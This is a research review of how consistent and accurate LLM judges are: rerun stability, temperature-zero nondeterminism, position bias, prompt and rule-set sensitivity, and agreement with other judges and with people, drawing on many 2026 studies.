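Norman and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, collecting about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges across nine providers over five weeks in March and April 2026. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, which have human preference labels; 350 items from JudgeBench, whose labels mark the objectively correct answer; and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench.

The judges made 118 passes through these benchmarks, all at temperature zero. In 63 passes, a judge evaluated each item once for comparison with the labels. Another 21 tested for position and length bias on MT-Bench. The remaining 34 measured consistency by having 17 judges evaluate each MT-Bench and JudgeBench item in both answer orders. The ten judges that the study groups as frontier and open-source systems did this three times, and the other seven did it five times. Norman and colleagues turned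 off response caching so that each repeat produced a new response. They also suppressed or limited the built-in reasoning of most models that had it.

| Judge | Test-retest, MT-Bench | Test-retest, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.979 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.978 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.974 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.935 | 0.906 |
| GLM-5 | 0.934 | 0.840 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.933 |
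| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.878 |
| Mean of all 17 | 0.944 | 0.913 |

The paper describes these figures as Krippendorff's alpha with all disagreements weighted equally, but they behave like raw agreement, the share of pairs of runs that give the same verdict. When one of three runs gives a different verdict from the other two, one-third of the runs dissent and two-thirds of the pairs disagree. The share of dissenting runs should therefore be about half the share of disagreeing pairs. For MiniMax M2.7 on MT-Bench, the paper's self-consistency figure implies that 5.7% of runs dissented. The test-retest figure is 0.888, which means 11.2% of pairs disagreed if it is raw agreement, almost exactly twice the share of dissenting runs. The other nine judges with three runs show nearly the same ratio.

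If the figures are raw agreement, correcting for chance would lower them. For a judge that picks each position about equally often, the average of 0.944 on MT-Bench would become an alpha of about 0.89 to 0.92, depending on how often it calls a tie. MiniMax's 0.888 would become roughly 0.78 to 0.83.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, also kept the temperature at zero and used ten runs per item. Four judges on Google's cloud platform compared answers from ten models with those from a fixed baseline model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's flip rate averaged 4.9% on Arena-Hard and 5.3% on AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark of everyday prompts. On the items where its verdict changed at least once, the rate was about 40%, which implies that only about one item in eight was unstable. In a pilot with one pair of models, reversing the order of the answers barely affected the flip rate (2.86% against 2.89%),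 so a shuffled order does not explain this instability.

Among the other judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a flip rate of 0.13% on Arena-Hard, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had rates of 5% to 10%. Yet in the study by Norman and colleagues, two runs of Haiku 4.5 disagreed on about 6.5% of MT-Bench comparisons, if the test-retest figure is raw agreement. Both studies used temperature zero, but they differed in the items, the prompts and how the judge returned its verdict, which Ayyagari forced into a fixed format. A judge's flip rate in one setup may therefore not carry over to another.

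Many users care more about a stable average than about stable individual verdicts. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) tested the judge for a German public-sector benchmark by running GPT-4o mini ten times per metric on 200 outputs per task. The scores varied even with the temperature set to zero and the random seed fixed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical standard deviation for one output was about 0.05. If that noise were independent across outputs, the average over 200 outputs would have a standard deviation of about 0.0035 and a 95% confidence interval about 0.014 wide. The reported intervals were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, which is narrow enough to tell a strong model from a weak one but about as large as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking.

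Ayyagari found a similar pattern in whole leaderboards. Gemini 2.5 Pro put the same models at the top in all ten runs, although some middle rankings changed. The two Claude Sonnet judges were less consistent, and their top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Judges | Temperature | Runs per item | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
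| Haldar and Hockenmaier | 3 open models | 0.6 | 3 | Alpha 0.27 to 0.56 on MT-Bench |
| Yagubyan | 2 small OpenAI models | 1 | 50 | Mean flip rates 13.3% and 13.9% |
| Norman and colleagues | 17 models | 0 | 3 or 5 | Test-retest 0.89 to 0.99 on MT-Bench |
| Ayyagari | 4 models | 0 | 10 | Flip rates 0.13% to 9.7% |

The form of alpha explains little of the gap on MT-Bench. Qwen3-32B's three verdicts were not unanimous on 38.7% of comparisons. On each of these, at least two of the three pairs of runs disagreed, so at most 74% of all pairs agreed. The judges in the study by Norman and colleagues agreed with themselves about 94% of the time, if their figures are raw agreement. Neither percentage is corrected for chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier used an ordered form of alpha, but an unordered form could not have exceeded about 0.61 for Qwen.

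Temperature is the best-supported explanation for the inconsistency, because several researchers changed it while keeping the judge and items the same. When Yagubyan set it to zero, GPT-4o-mini's mean flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% and GPT-4.1-mini's from 13.9% to 7.9%. The comparison slightly exaggerates the effect because Yagubyan ran each pair only ten times at zero. If a judge chooses at random, the expected flip rate is 44% over 50 runs but only 38% over ten, since small samples tend to be more lopsided. That difference is too small to account for the falls.

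In a similar test in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The correlation between the judge's five-run average scores and the intended ranking stayed near 0.88, but a single run at temperature 1 would probably rank the responses less well.

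In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark student essays three to five times at temperature 0.7 and repeated part of the work at temperature 0. Sunkavalli attributes most of the variation between repeats to the temperature setting.

Consistency also varies by model, even within a single study. Alphas on SummaC ranged from 0.33 to 0.79 across models under the same procedure and temperature, and Ayyagari's flip rates varied more than fortyfold across judges on one platform.

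The effect of item difficulty is harder to isolate. Yagubyan reports a mean flip rate of 2.9% for easy pairs and 23.6% for hard ones, but defines "hard" as having a high flip rate, so the contrast is partly circular. Norman and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing benchmarks. Most judges were less stable on JudgeBench, which is meant to be harder than MT-Bench, and GLM-5 fell from 0.934 to 0.840. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench, did not become less stable. This suggests that instability depends on how hard an item is for the particular judge.

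*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tests Jev, a system that returns the probability that an answer meets a criterion. In five passes over a set of chemistry answers, about 3% of Jev's verdicts changed at least once. All of these were close calls, with an average probability within 0.1 of 0.5. In the same study, an LLM judge called Luna judged 82 items twice and gave the same verdict both times on 71 of them.

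Suppressing reasoning could also have made the judges in the study by Norman and colleagues more consistent, but the evidence is mixed. Yamauchi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with and without written reasoning. When the prompt included criteria and a reference answer, alpha was 0.908 with reasoning and 0.912 without. When it included neither criteria nor a reference answer, alpha was 0.896 with reasoning and 0.833 without, so reasoning seems to have made the judge more consistent when it had less guidance. The built-in reasoning of newer models is often much longer, and none of these experiments compared the same judge with and without it.

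In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), four OpenAI models each graded the notebooks of 23 students five times. GPT-4.1, which can run at temperature zero, gave 65.2% of students the same total every time, and no student's total varied by more than one point. GPT-5, a reasoning model, gave only 13.0% of students the same total every time, and one student's total varied by five points. But the GPT-5 models in the study required a temperature of at least 1, so GPT-5's instability could come from the temperature, the reasoning or something else about the model.

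The same problem limits the comparison between the MT-Bench studies. Qwen3-32B ran as a reasoning model at temperature 0.6, while Qwen 3 8B ran at temperature 0 with reasoning off. The items also differed, because Haldar and Hockenmaier kept only comparisons with at least two human labels. Temperature is probably the largest cause of the gap, but the data aren't enough to measure how much each cause contributed.

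They also provide little evidence about the strongest judges of late 2026. The newest models in the study by Norman and colleagues came out in March 2026, and there is little data from repeated runs of later models.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same output

A judge's verdict can change between runs even at temperature zero, because rounding depends on how the server groups requests. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that running exactly the same batch of requests again may give exactly the same output. However, a user's second request usually arrives alongside different requests.

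Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this variation at temperature zero, because the seed controls random draws and there are none at that setting. Consistent with this, the judge that Dalerci and colleagues tested varied despite a fixed seed.

Rounding matters most when the model is nearly undecided. If the choice is between two tokens and the gap between their raw scores changes by a small amount d, the probability p of the first token changes by about:

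change in probability = p × (1 − p) × d

At p = 0.5 the change is 0.25 × d. At p = 0.99 it is only about 0.01 × d, and the second token has almost no chance of overtaking the first. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this pattern across several chip types, batch sizes and models. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8.

A judge that writes an explanation first has more chances to diverge than one that gives its verdict as a single token, because a near-tie at any word can lead to a different explanation and then a different verdict. *Beyond Reproducibility* also found that the models had similar amounts of variation in their token probabilities. Large differences between judges at temperature zero may therefore come from how often near-ties occur and how much the judges write. Ayyagari did not test the causes, but mentions two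 others that could contribute. One is changes in hardware. The other is that some models send each token through only some of their components, and which components they use can depend on other users' requests.

According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), serving software has begun to include code that makes outputs independent of the batch. This code can slow the server down. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed repeatable output forced the whole batch through the slower code, and the server's output rate fell by 56%. *LLM-42* suggests that this slowdown may be why people mostly use deterministic inference for debugging and verification. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explores training as another way to reduce these token flips. It lists LLM judging among the uses where people wrongly assume that output is repeatable.

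### Whether a repeatable verdict is better

A repeatable output can hide uncertainty. A judge that assigns 51% probability to "A" and 49% to "B" will always answer "A" at temperature zero if the hardware behaves identically on every run. Someone who reruns it will see complete agreement and no sign that the decision was close.

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, made this argument early, calling the problem "fixed randomness". They had three small open models choose the best of five answers to each of 55 questions, 100 times at each of five temperatures. To measure reliability they used McDonald's omega, a coefficient from psychological testing that usually shows how well a set of questionnaire items measures one trait. They treated each of the 100 runs as an item. When the errors in different runs are independent, the formula is:

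omega = (sum of loadings)² ÷ ((sum of loadings)² + sum of error variances)

A run's loading is how strongly it relates to the judge's underlying verdict, and its error variance is the part of its variance that this verdict does not explain. Omega was between 0.42 and 0.80 at temperatures from 0.25 to 1, and exactly 1 at temperature zero for every judge and benchmark. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty ran the models on their own hardware, where they could avoid the changing batches of a hosted service.

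The lower values are hard to interpret. Omega describes the combined result of all 100 runs. If the runs are equally informative, the Spearman-Brown formula converts an omega of 0.70 for 100 runs into a reliability of only 0.02 for one run, which would mean that the verdicts were almost pure noise. Omega also needs numbers, but the verdicts were letters from A to E with no natural order. MT-Bench supplied only eight questions, one from each category, from which to estimate 100 loadings. Raw agreement or unordered alpha would have been easier to interpret, and later studies have mostly used such measures.

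There is some evidence that turning sampling off makes judges slightly less accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared judges' verdicts on SummaC with human labels. They used balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones.

| Judge | Average sampled run | Standard deviation between runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 2.06 points | 58.4% |
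| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% | 0.50 points | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 0.32 points | 79.2% |

All three accuracies fell, but none by more than one standard deviation of the variation between runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that removing the variation hurts performance, but such small differences are weak evidence for that. Yamauchi and colleagues also found a lower correlation with human scores when sampling was off. For GPT-4o, it was 0.635 for one score without sampling and 0.666 for the average of five sampled scores, so the difference may come from averaging alone.

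A more consistent evaluator can still agree less with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small models scored each response three times. Llama 3 8B repeated its exact score more often than Qwen2.5 7B (97.3% against 92.3%), but its scores correlated less strongly with human ratings.

### Rerunning a judge after an update

All these experiments took place over a short period. Over months, a provider may withdraw a model or replace it under the same name, so a later run may measure a different judge. Sunkavalli checked for this by having every judge mark the same 12 essays at temperature zero at the start of data collection, partway through and at the end. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable partway through the study and failed all 12 checks.

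Sunkavalli also compared five older models with their successors. All five replacements changed how severely the judge marked, by as much as 133 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000. No one could have predicted these shifts by rerunning the old model. Marking the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays.

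## Changing the order, wording or rules

Changing an input in a way that should not affect the verdict can sometimes reveal errors that a judge makes every time, which rerunning it on an identical input cannot. If a judge picks answer A over answer B, then picks B when the two swap places, researchers can tell without a human label that at least one verdict is wrong. They have run similar tests by rewording the instructions and by asking about one rule at a time instead of a whole list.

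### Every pair in both orders

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, a test built on this principle. Its 650 questions come from RewardBench 2 and from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Each question has six answers, which make 15 pairs. The judge sees each pair twice, once in each order, and picks an answer or calls a tie. The full test takes 19,500 judgments, which cost less than $7 with a cheap model.

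Six models of very different ability wrote the easy set of answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all of the hard set, so the six answers to each question tend to be close in quality. Judging the hard set is more like choosing the best of several drafts by one model, which developers do during training. Human graders took 10.4 minutes for a hard comparison and 7.3 for an easy one. The results for one judge barely changed when Qwen3-235B wrote the hard answers instead, so the difficulty is not specific to Gemini's style.

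Feng and colleagues compute two measures for each question and average them over all the questions:

- Intra-pair instability is the share of pairs on which the two orders give conflicting verdicts. It is a position flip rate based on one run in each order.
- Weak total order violation is the smallest number of judgments that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed.

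Suppose a question has three answers, A, B and C, giving three pairs and six judgments. The table shows the picks of two imaginary judges.

| Pair | Judge 1 | Judge 1, answers swapped | Judge 2 | Judge 2, answers swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A | A | A |
| B and C | B | B | B | B |
| A and C | A | C | C | C |

Judge 1 picks whichever of A and C comes first. One of its three pairs is unstable, so its instability is 0.33. Changing its single verdict for C over A would leave a consistent ranking of A, B, C, so it has one violation. Judge 2 gives the same verdict in both orders for every pair, so its instability is zero. But it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Removing this circle requires changing the verdict on one pair in both orders, so it has two violations.

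A ranking can agree with at most one of two conflicting verdicts, so every unstable pair adds at least one violation. With 15 pairs per question, the number of violations is at least 15 times the instability. Any further violations come from circles and other contradictions between pairs.

| Judge | Instability, easy | Instability, hard | Violations, easy | Violations, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
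| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 | 1.09 | 4.08 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.098 | 0.331 | 1.49 | 5.18 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 | 2.16 | 6.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.221 | 0.573 | 3.41 | 8.87 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.279 | 0.464 | 4.43 | 7.69 |
| People | 0.145 | 0.332 | 2.24 | 6.52 |

Across all 13 judges, average instability was 0.15 on the easy set and 0.41 on the hard set. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most stable on both, but its instability still rose from 0.072 to 0.250. The paper's abstract says GPT-5 also fails in nearly a quarter of hard cases, but the detailed results list an instability of 0.436 for GPT-5-Chat.

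Nearly all the violations come from unstable pairs. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard set, they account for at least 3.75 of the 4.08. Circles are rare in any one group of three answers, but there are many such groups. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) found average violation rates of only 0.8% to 4.1% on SummEval, yet between 33% and 67% of documents had at least one circle. Eight summaries of one document, for example, make 56 groups of three. If each had an independent 1% chance of forming a circle, 43% of documents would contain one. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues) describes a related contradiction, in which a judge calls A equal to B and B equal to C but finds a difference between A and C.

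The judges ran at their default temperatures, so some verdicts will have changed because of sampling rather than order. For at least one judge, order seems to have been the main cause. Feng and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B ten times, and the standard deviation of its overall instability was about 0.0015. If every pair had been equally likely to be unstable in each run, the standard deviation would have been between 0.003 and 0.005. The lower figure suggests that mostly the same pairs were unstable each time.

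The human figures come from 20 graduate students, who compared answers to 50 of the questions. Their instability was 0.145 on the easy set and 0.332 on the hard set, which Feng and colleagues take as evidence that human labels are an unreliable gold standard. Different people saw the two orders of each pair, so that nobody could remember an earlier choice. The human figures therefore combine any effect of order with ordinary disagreement between people, while the LLM figures compare each judge only with itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lower instability does not mean that it is more consistent than one careful person would be.

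The design also helps explain why the students' verdicts contradicted each other so much across pairs, since verdicts from many people with different tastes are unlikely to fit one ranking. On the hard set, the students' verdicts had 1.5 violations per question beyond those that unstable pairs require, while no LLM judge had more than 0.9.

### One rubric for each question

Feng and colleagues suspected that judges apply different criteria to the same question depending on which answers they are comparing. They call this situational preference. To test this, they had the judge write one rubric (a list of criteria) for each question and use it for all 15 pairs. On the hard set, instability fell by 16.1% and violations by 11.0%. These are relative reductions, so an instability of 0.40 would fall to about 0.34.

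The gain is useful, but it only weakly supports the explanation. Instability compares two verdicts on the same two answers, so criteria that shift from one pair to the next cannot cause it directly. Shifting criteria should instead produce contradictions between pairs, and those do not seem to have fallen. One example is a judge with an instability of 0.40 and 6.3 violations, at least 6.0 of which come from unstable pairs. If both reductions apply to this judge, it ends up with 5.6 violations, 5.0 of them from unstable pairs, and the rest would have grown from 0.3 to 0.6. A rubric may help simply because it gives the judge more guidance.

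*RULERS* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) treats the rubric itself as a source of instability, because a judge can interpret the same rubric differently under different prompts. Its method locks the rubric and ties scores to evidence.

Reasoning before the verdict also made most judges more stable in SAGE. When Feng and colleagues told the judges to give a verdict without an explanation, Qwen3-30B became 52% less stable on the hard set, though DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved. Raising the reasoning setting of gpt-oss-120b from low to high also made it more stable. Training a model specifically as a judge improved stability in most cases. M-Prometheus-7B had an instability of 0.528 on the hard set, compared with 0.815 for its base model, but the smaller JudgeLRM-3B was worse than its own base model (0.757 against 0.687). Panels were usually a little more stable than their best member, while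 debates were usually less stable than a single judge.

Judges with low instability also tended to be more accurate. Across the 13 judges, the rank correlation between instability and error rate was 0.80 on LLMBar and 0.89 on RewardBench 2. Swapping the answers is therefore an easy way to identify poor judges. It cannot prove that a judge is good, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would have no instability and no violations.

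### Stable judges that depend on position

SAGE used one run in each order. Norman and colleagues also repeated the runs, so the effect of swapping the answers can be compared with the variation between identical runs. They also calculated position bias, which is how far one position's share of wins is from one half. The table covers six of their judges on MT-Bench. Its first column is based on the assumption that their test-retest figures are raw agreement.

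| Judge | Verdicts that differ between reruns | Verdicts that differ after a swap | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.8% | 18.9% | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.2% | 12.2% | 0.125 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 11.2% | 18.1% | 0.020 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.8% | 11.4% | 0.083 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.3% | 3.5% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 3.8% | 0.004 |

Qwen 3 8B, the judge with the highest test-retest reliability in the study, also had the highest position bias. On MT-Bench, rerunning it almost never changed a verdict, but swapping the order of the two answers changed nearly one in five. On JudgeBench, a swap changed 36.7%. Each JudgeBench item has one correct answer, so at least one of two conflicting verdicts is wrong. At least 18% of Qwen's verdicts there were therefore wrong. Reruns in a fixed order would have exposed very few of these mistakes.

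Ties probably inflate Qwen's bias figure of 0.192. A bias that large would normally mean that one position won about 69% of the verdicts, but Qwen's verdicts did not change often enough for that. If a judge never calls a tie, every pair that keeps its winner after a swap gives one win to each position, so only the pairs that change winner can create a bias. A flip rate of 18.9% therefore allows a bias of at most 0.095. A tie counts as a win for neither position, so a judge that calls many ties can score well above zero even if order has no effect on its verdicts. The contrast between swaps and reruns is better evidence that Qwen's verdicts depend on position.

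A model with low position bias can still change many of its verdicts when the answers are swapped. MiniMax M2.7 had a bias of only 0.020 but changed 18.1% of its verdicts. Much of that instability also appears on reruns. The rest could come from the model favouring the first position on some questions and the second on others, which cancels out in the average.

Several of the strongest judges had much less position bias. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 both had a bias of 0.004, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 0.015. Opus changed its verdict about as often on a rerun as after a swap, so there is no sign that order affected it. Norman and colleagues had predicted a bias below 0.05 for three recent reasoning models, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro met that prediction, at 0.038. GPT-5.4 had 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 had 0.094, though all three ran with their built-in reasoning suppressed or limited. A developer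 can't safely infer position bias from a judge's age or maker. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, had the lowest bias of all 21 judges (0.002), while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same maker, had 0.125.

As in SAGE, harder comparisons made most judges more dependent on order. The average position flip rate rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 7.7% to 25.3%. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose test-retest figures had also held up on JudgeBench, fell to about 2%.

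### Rewording the prompt

Yagubyan tested whether two prompts with the same meaning lead to the same verdicts. In the first, Yagubyan told the model that it was an impartial judge. In the second, Yagubyan asked it to act as a fair and unbiased evaluator and added step-by-step instructions. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared ten pairs of answers 20 times with each prompt.

The majority verdict changed in five of the 20 cases (25%), two for GPT-4o-mini and three for GPT-4.1-mini. Flip rates rose or fell by an average of 13.4 percentage points and were generally higher with the second prompt.

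Twenty cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 49%. Yagubyan also reports no control in which the same prompt ran in two separate batches, which matters for close pairs. If a judge picks A with a probability of 0.55 and B otherwise, two batches of 20 runs of the same prompt will have opposite majorities about 29% of the time. Most of Yagubyan's pairs were less evenly balanced than that, so chance could explain some of the five changes but probably not all of them.

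Feng and colleagues also tried several prompts with Qwen3-4B as the judge and found no material change in its instability or violations. This is consistent with Yagubyan's result, because an average over thousands of pairs can stay the same while many individual verdicts change.

Möller and Ostermann (2026) report that the same model also gives systematically different scores depending on whether it has to answer with a rating from 1 to 5 or with true or false. They looked for the cause inside three families of open models and found that judgments on quite different tasks relied on a small shared set of components in the middle and later layers. Disabling these components destroyed the ability to judge, but in some of the models it left factual knowledge intact.

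### Scores and choices

A larger change is to ask judges to choose between two answers instead of scoring each one. Yagubyan's judges named winners even though the score gaps were very small. Statistical tests found no significant difference in scores between the two sets of answers, and Yagubyan concludes that forced choices can make answers seem to differ in quality when they don't.

The data do not quite support that. The tests can detect only an overall difference between the two models' scores across all 29 questions. If the judge clearly preferred one model's answer on half the questions and the other model's on the rest, the differences would cancel out and the test would find nothing. The score gaps within pairs are also larger than noise would produce. Repeated scores for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so with 50 scores per answer, two equally good answers would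 differ by about 0.1 points on average. The actual gaps, 0.19 and 0.36, were two to four times that, so at least some of the pairs did differ slightly in the judges' scores. A judge that gives both answers a 9 may still slightly prefer one, and only a direct comparison can reveal that.

Feng and colleagues tested the same thing on a larger scale. Each judge scored each answer twice, and the researchers checked whether the answer with the higher average also won the direct comparison. For GPT-5-Chat, the scores and the direct comparisons agreed on 77.7% of the easy pairs and 41.5% of the hard ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they agreed on 68.5% and 32.5%. DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest rate on the hard pairs, at 20.2%.

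If there were no ties, choosing at random between two answers would match the scores half the time. The low match rates on the hard set therefore probably reflect many pairs with equal scores, as well as reversals, in which the lower-scored answer wins. If the scores are equal but the direct comparison has a clear winner, the scale may only be too coarse. A reversal, which Wang and colleagues call score-comparison inconsistency, means that one of the two formats has given the wrong result. Feng and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the scores, arguing that judges are poorly calibrated to the scale and that a direct comparison gives them more information. But direct comparisons are also least stable on the hard set, so they are not a reliable standard for checking the scores.

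### One rule or the whole list

Some judges check whether an answer breaks any of a list of rules. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (November 2026), Liao, Nadeem and colleagues describe a contradiction they call multi-rule inconsistency. A judge finds that an answer breaks a rule when checking that rule alone, but finds no violation when checking a full list that includes it.

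In one of their examples, a parent asks whether it is safe to give melatonin to a 10-year-old. The AI's reply calls it generally safe, suggests trying it for a few weeks and does not advise seeing a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5, acting as the judge, found that the reply broke a rule against giving regulated advice. When it received the full set of 57 rules, taken from OpenAI's published Model Spec, it reported no major violations and only a possible minor concern about a missing disclaimer.

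In another case, a user who feels "a bit buzzed" asks whether to drive instead of a much drunker friend, and the AI says yes. GPT-OSS-120B first judged that this reply could encourage illegal behaviour. When shown all 57 rules, it judged that the same reply encouraged safe behaviour. Olmo-3-32B made a similar switch on a rule against encouraging self-harm. The judge in the melatonin case still identified a problem but gave it less weight, whereas the judge in the driving case interpreted the reply differently.

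Liao and colleagues found that when judges were inconsistent, they were nearly always more lenient on a rule that was part of a larger set. Every model they tested became more inconsistent as the number of rules increased. They suspect that training contributes, because developers often reward models for following individual rules and not for handling a whole set.

The contradiction alone does not show which verdict is right. A judge that checks 57 rules separately can raise a false alarm on any of them. If each check wrongly flagged 2% of harmless answers, independently of the others, 68% of harmless answers would receive at least one flag. The stricter verdict may therefore be wrong in some cases, and identifying those cases requires a correct label for each rule. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) provide such labels in MCJudgeBench, a benchmark for judging answers to instructions with several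 requirements. It labels each requirement as met, partly met or not met, and includes variations of the judge's prompt to test stability.

Liao and colleagues also tried to make the judge more consistent. Training it further and rewriting the rules more clearly helped, but prompting it to reason in a structured way did not reliably help.

Earlier work helps explain why clearer rules might matter. *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an experiment in which five models applied 56 rules, adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, to 5,000 real user scenarios. For 20 of the rules, the models' judgments differed in more than half of the scenarios. When a rule is this open to interpretation, a single judge may also interpret it differently depending on whether it appears alone or in a long list.

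## Agreement between judges and with people

Two judges can each be stable and still disagree. In Yagubyan's repeated comparisons, the majority verdicts of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini matched on 22 of the 29 pairs (76% raw agreement, kappa of 0.51). A majority over 50 runs removes most of the sampling noise, so the mismatches come largely from differences between the models. Five of the seven were on writing or coding questions. In three, GPT-4.1-mini called a tie where GPT-4o-mini picked a winner. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement runs from about 58% to 88%. The result is also limited to two models from the same company.

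### How far judges agree with each other

*Evaluating AI Agents* (kaiqi, 2026) describes a larger test that Microsoft ran with five OpenAI models as judges. The models read conversations with an assistant that looks up maps and weather, and decided whether it had understood and met the user's request. Pairs of models gave the same pass/fail verdict 75.6% of the time and the same score from 1 to 5 only 58.7% of the time. With a second version of the evaluator, these figures rose to 88.9% and 69.9%. People agree with each other on 89% to 93% of pass/fail verdicts and 60% to 70% of scores, so the models then agreed about as often as people do.

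The second version still matched human experts on only 75.7% of pass/fail verdicts, up from 66.0%. If each judge matched the experts that often and made its errors independently, two judges would agree on about 63% of cases. The judges actually agreed on 88.9%, which suggests that they mostly disagreed with the experts on the same cases.

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, August 2026) covers more companies and many more items. It used 3,808 tasks in which a model had to call software tools in the right order. Six judges marked each attempt 0, 0.5 or 1 on four criteria. Kappa between judges was only about 0.42, even when they could see the correct sequence of calls. Seeing the sequence did not help every judge, as GPT-5.4's marks moved 1.5 percentage points further from those of a rule-based scorer and Gemini 2.5 Pro's moved 3.9 points further.

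Newer judges can have high raw agreement but a much lower kappa. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Command A agreed on 91% to 95% of verdicts about whether an outcome was correct, but kappa was only 0.40 to 0.58. These figures imply chance agreement of 83% to 89%, so the judges must have given nearly all the outcomes the same label. When they had to classify the justification behind each outcome, raw agreement fell to between 56% and 69%.

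Finer scales leave more room for disagreement. In *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), two judges rated error severity on a nine-level scale. Their weighted kappa over 60,568 records was 0.285 with penalties proportional to the distance between scores, and 0.374 with penalties proportional to the square of that distance.

Agreement between judges looks much higher when they rank whole systems than when they judge single answers. *Magis-Bench* (2026) used four judges from three companies to rank models on legal tasks. Kendall's tau between two judges' rankings averaged 0.913, which means they put about 96% of model pairs in the same order. Disagreements about single answers partly cancel out in a ranking, which raises agreement. A preference shared by all four judges would also raise it.

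### Agreement with human labels

Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges with the labels of three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.376 for GPT-5.4-mini to 0.511 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On JudgeBench, where the labels mark the objectively correct answer, kappa ranged from 0.271 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6.

A judge's rank on one benchmark was a poor predictor of its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 ranked seventeenth on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench. Ranks changed this much largely because the judges were so close on MT-Bench, where the kappas of judges with adjacent ranks differed by less than 0.01 on average. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked near the top on all three benchmarks.

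Medical studies tend to report closer agreement with people. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found a median raw agreement with experts of 0.83 across 13 studies and a median kappa of 0.78 across 10. These medians come from different sets of studies, so the small gap between them does not show how much agreement was due to chance. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three judges checked replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Their kappas with the human consensus were 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75, slightly higher than their kappas with each other (0.51 to 0.70). In Microsoft's result, by contrast, the judges agreed with each other more often than with people.

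### Why exact match and kappa differ so much

On MT-Bench, the judges in the study by Norman and colleagues chose the same winner as people 79% to 85% of the time, yet their kappas were about 0.4 to 0.5. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement. They describe the labels (A, B or tie) as balanced, which would put chance agreement near one third. The arithmetic does not support this. With an exact match of 0.85 and chance agreement of one third, kappa would be:

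(0.85 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33) = 0.78

To bring kappa down to 0.48, chance agreement would have to be about 0.71, which is impossible with balanced labels.

The more likely cause is that exact match leaves out every comparison that people labelled a tie, while kappa seems to include them. A hypothetical example gives almost exactly the reported pattern. Suppose people label 100 comparisons, with 40 wins for A, 40 for B and 20 ties. Suppose also that the judge never calls a tie, picks A and B equally often, and agrees with people on 68 of the 80 comparisons that have a winner. Its exact match is 68/80, or 0.85. Over all 100 comparisons, it agrees with people on 68% and chance agreement is 40%, so kappa is (0.68 − 0.40) ÷ 0.60, or 0.47.

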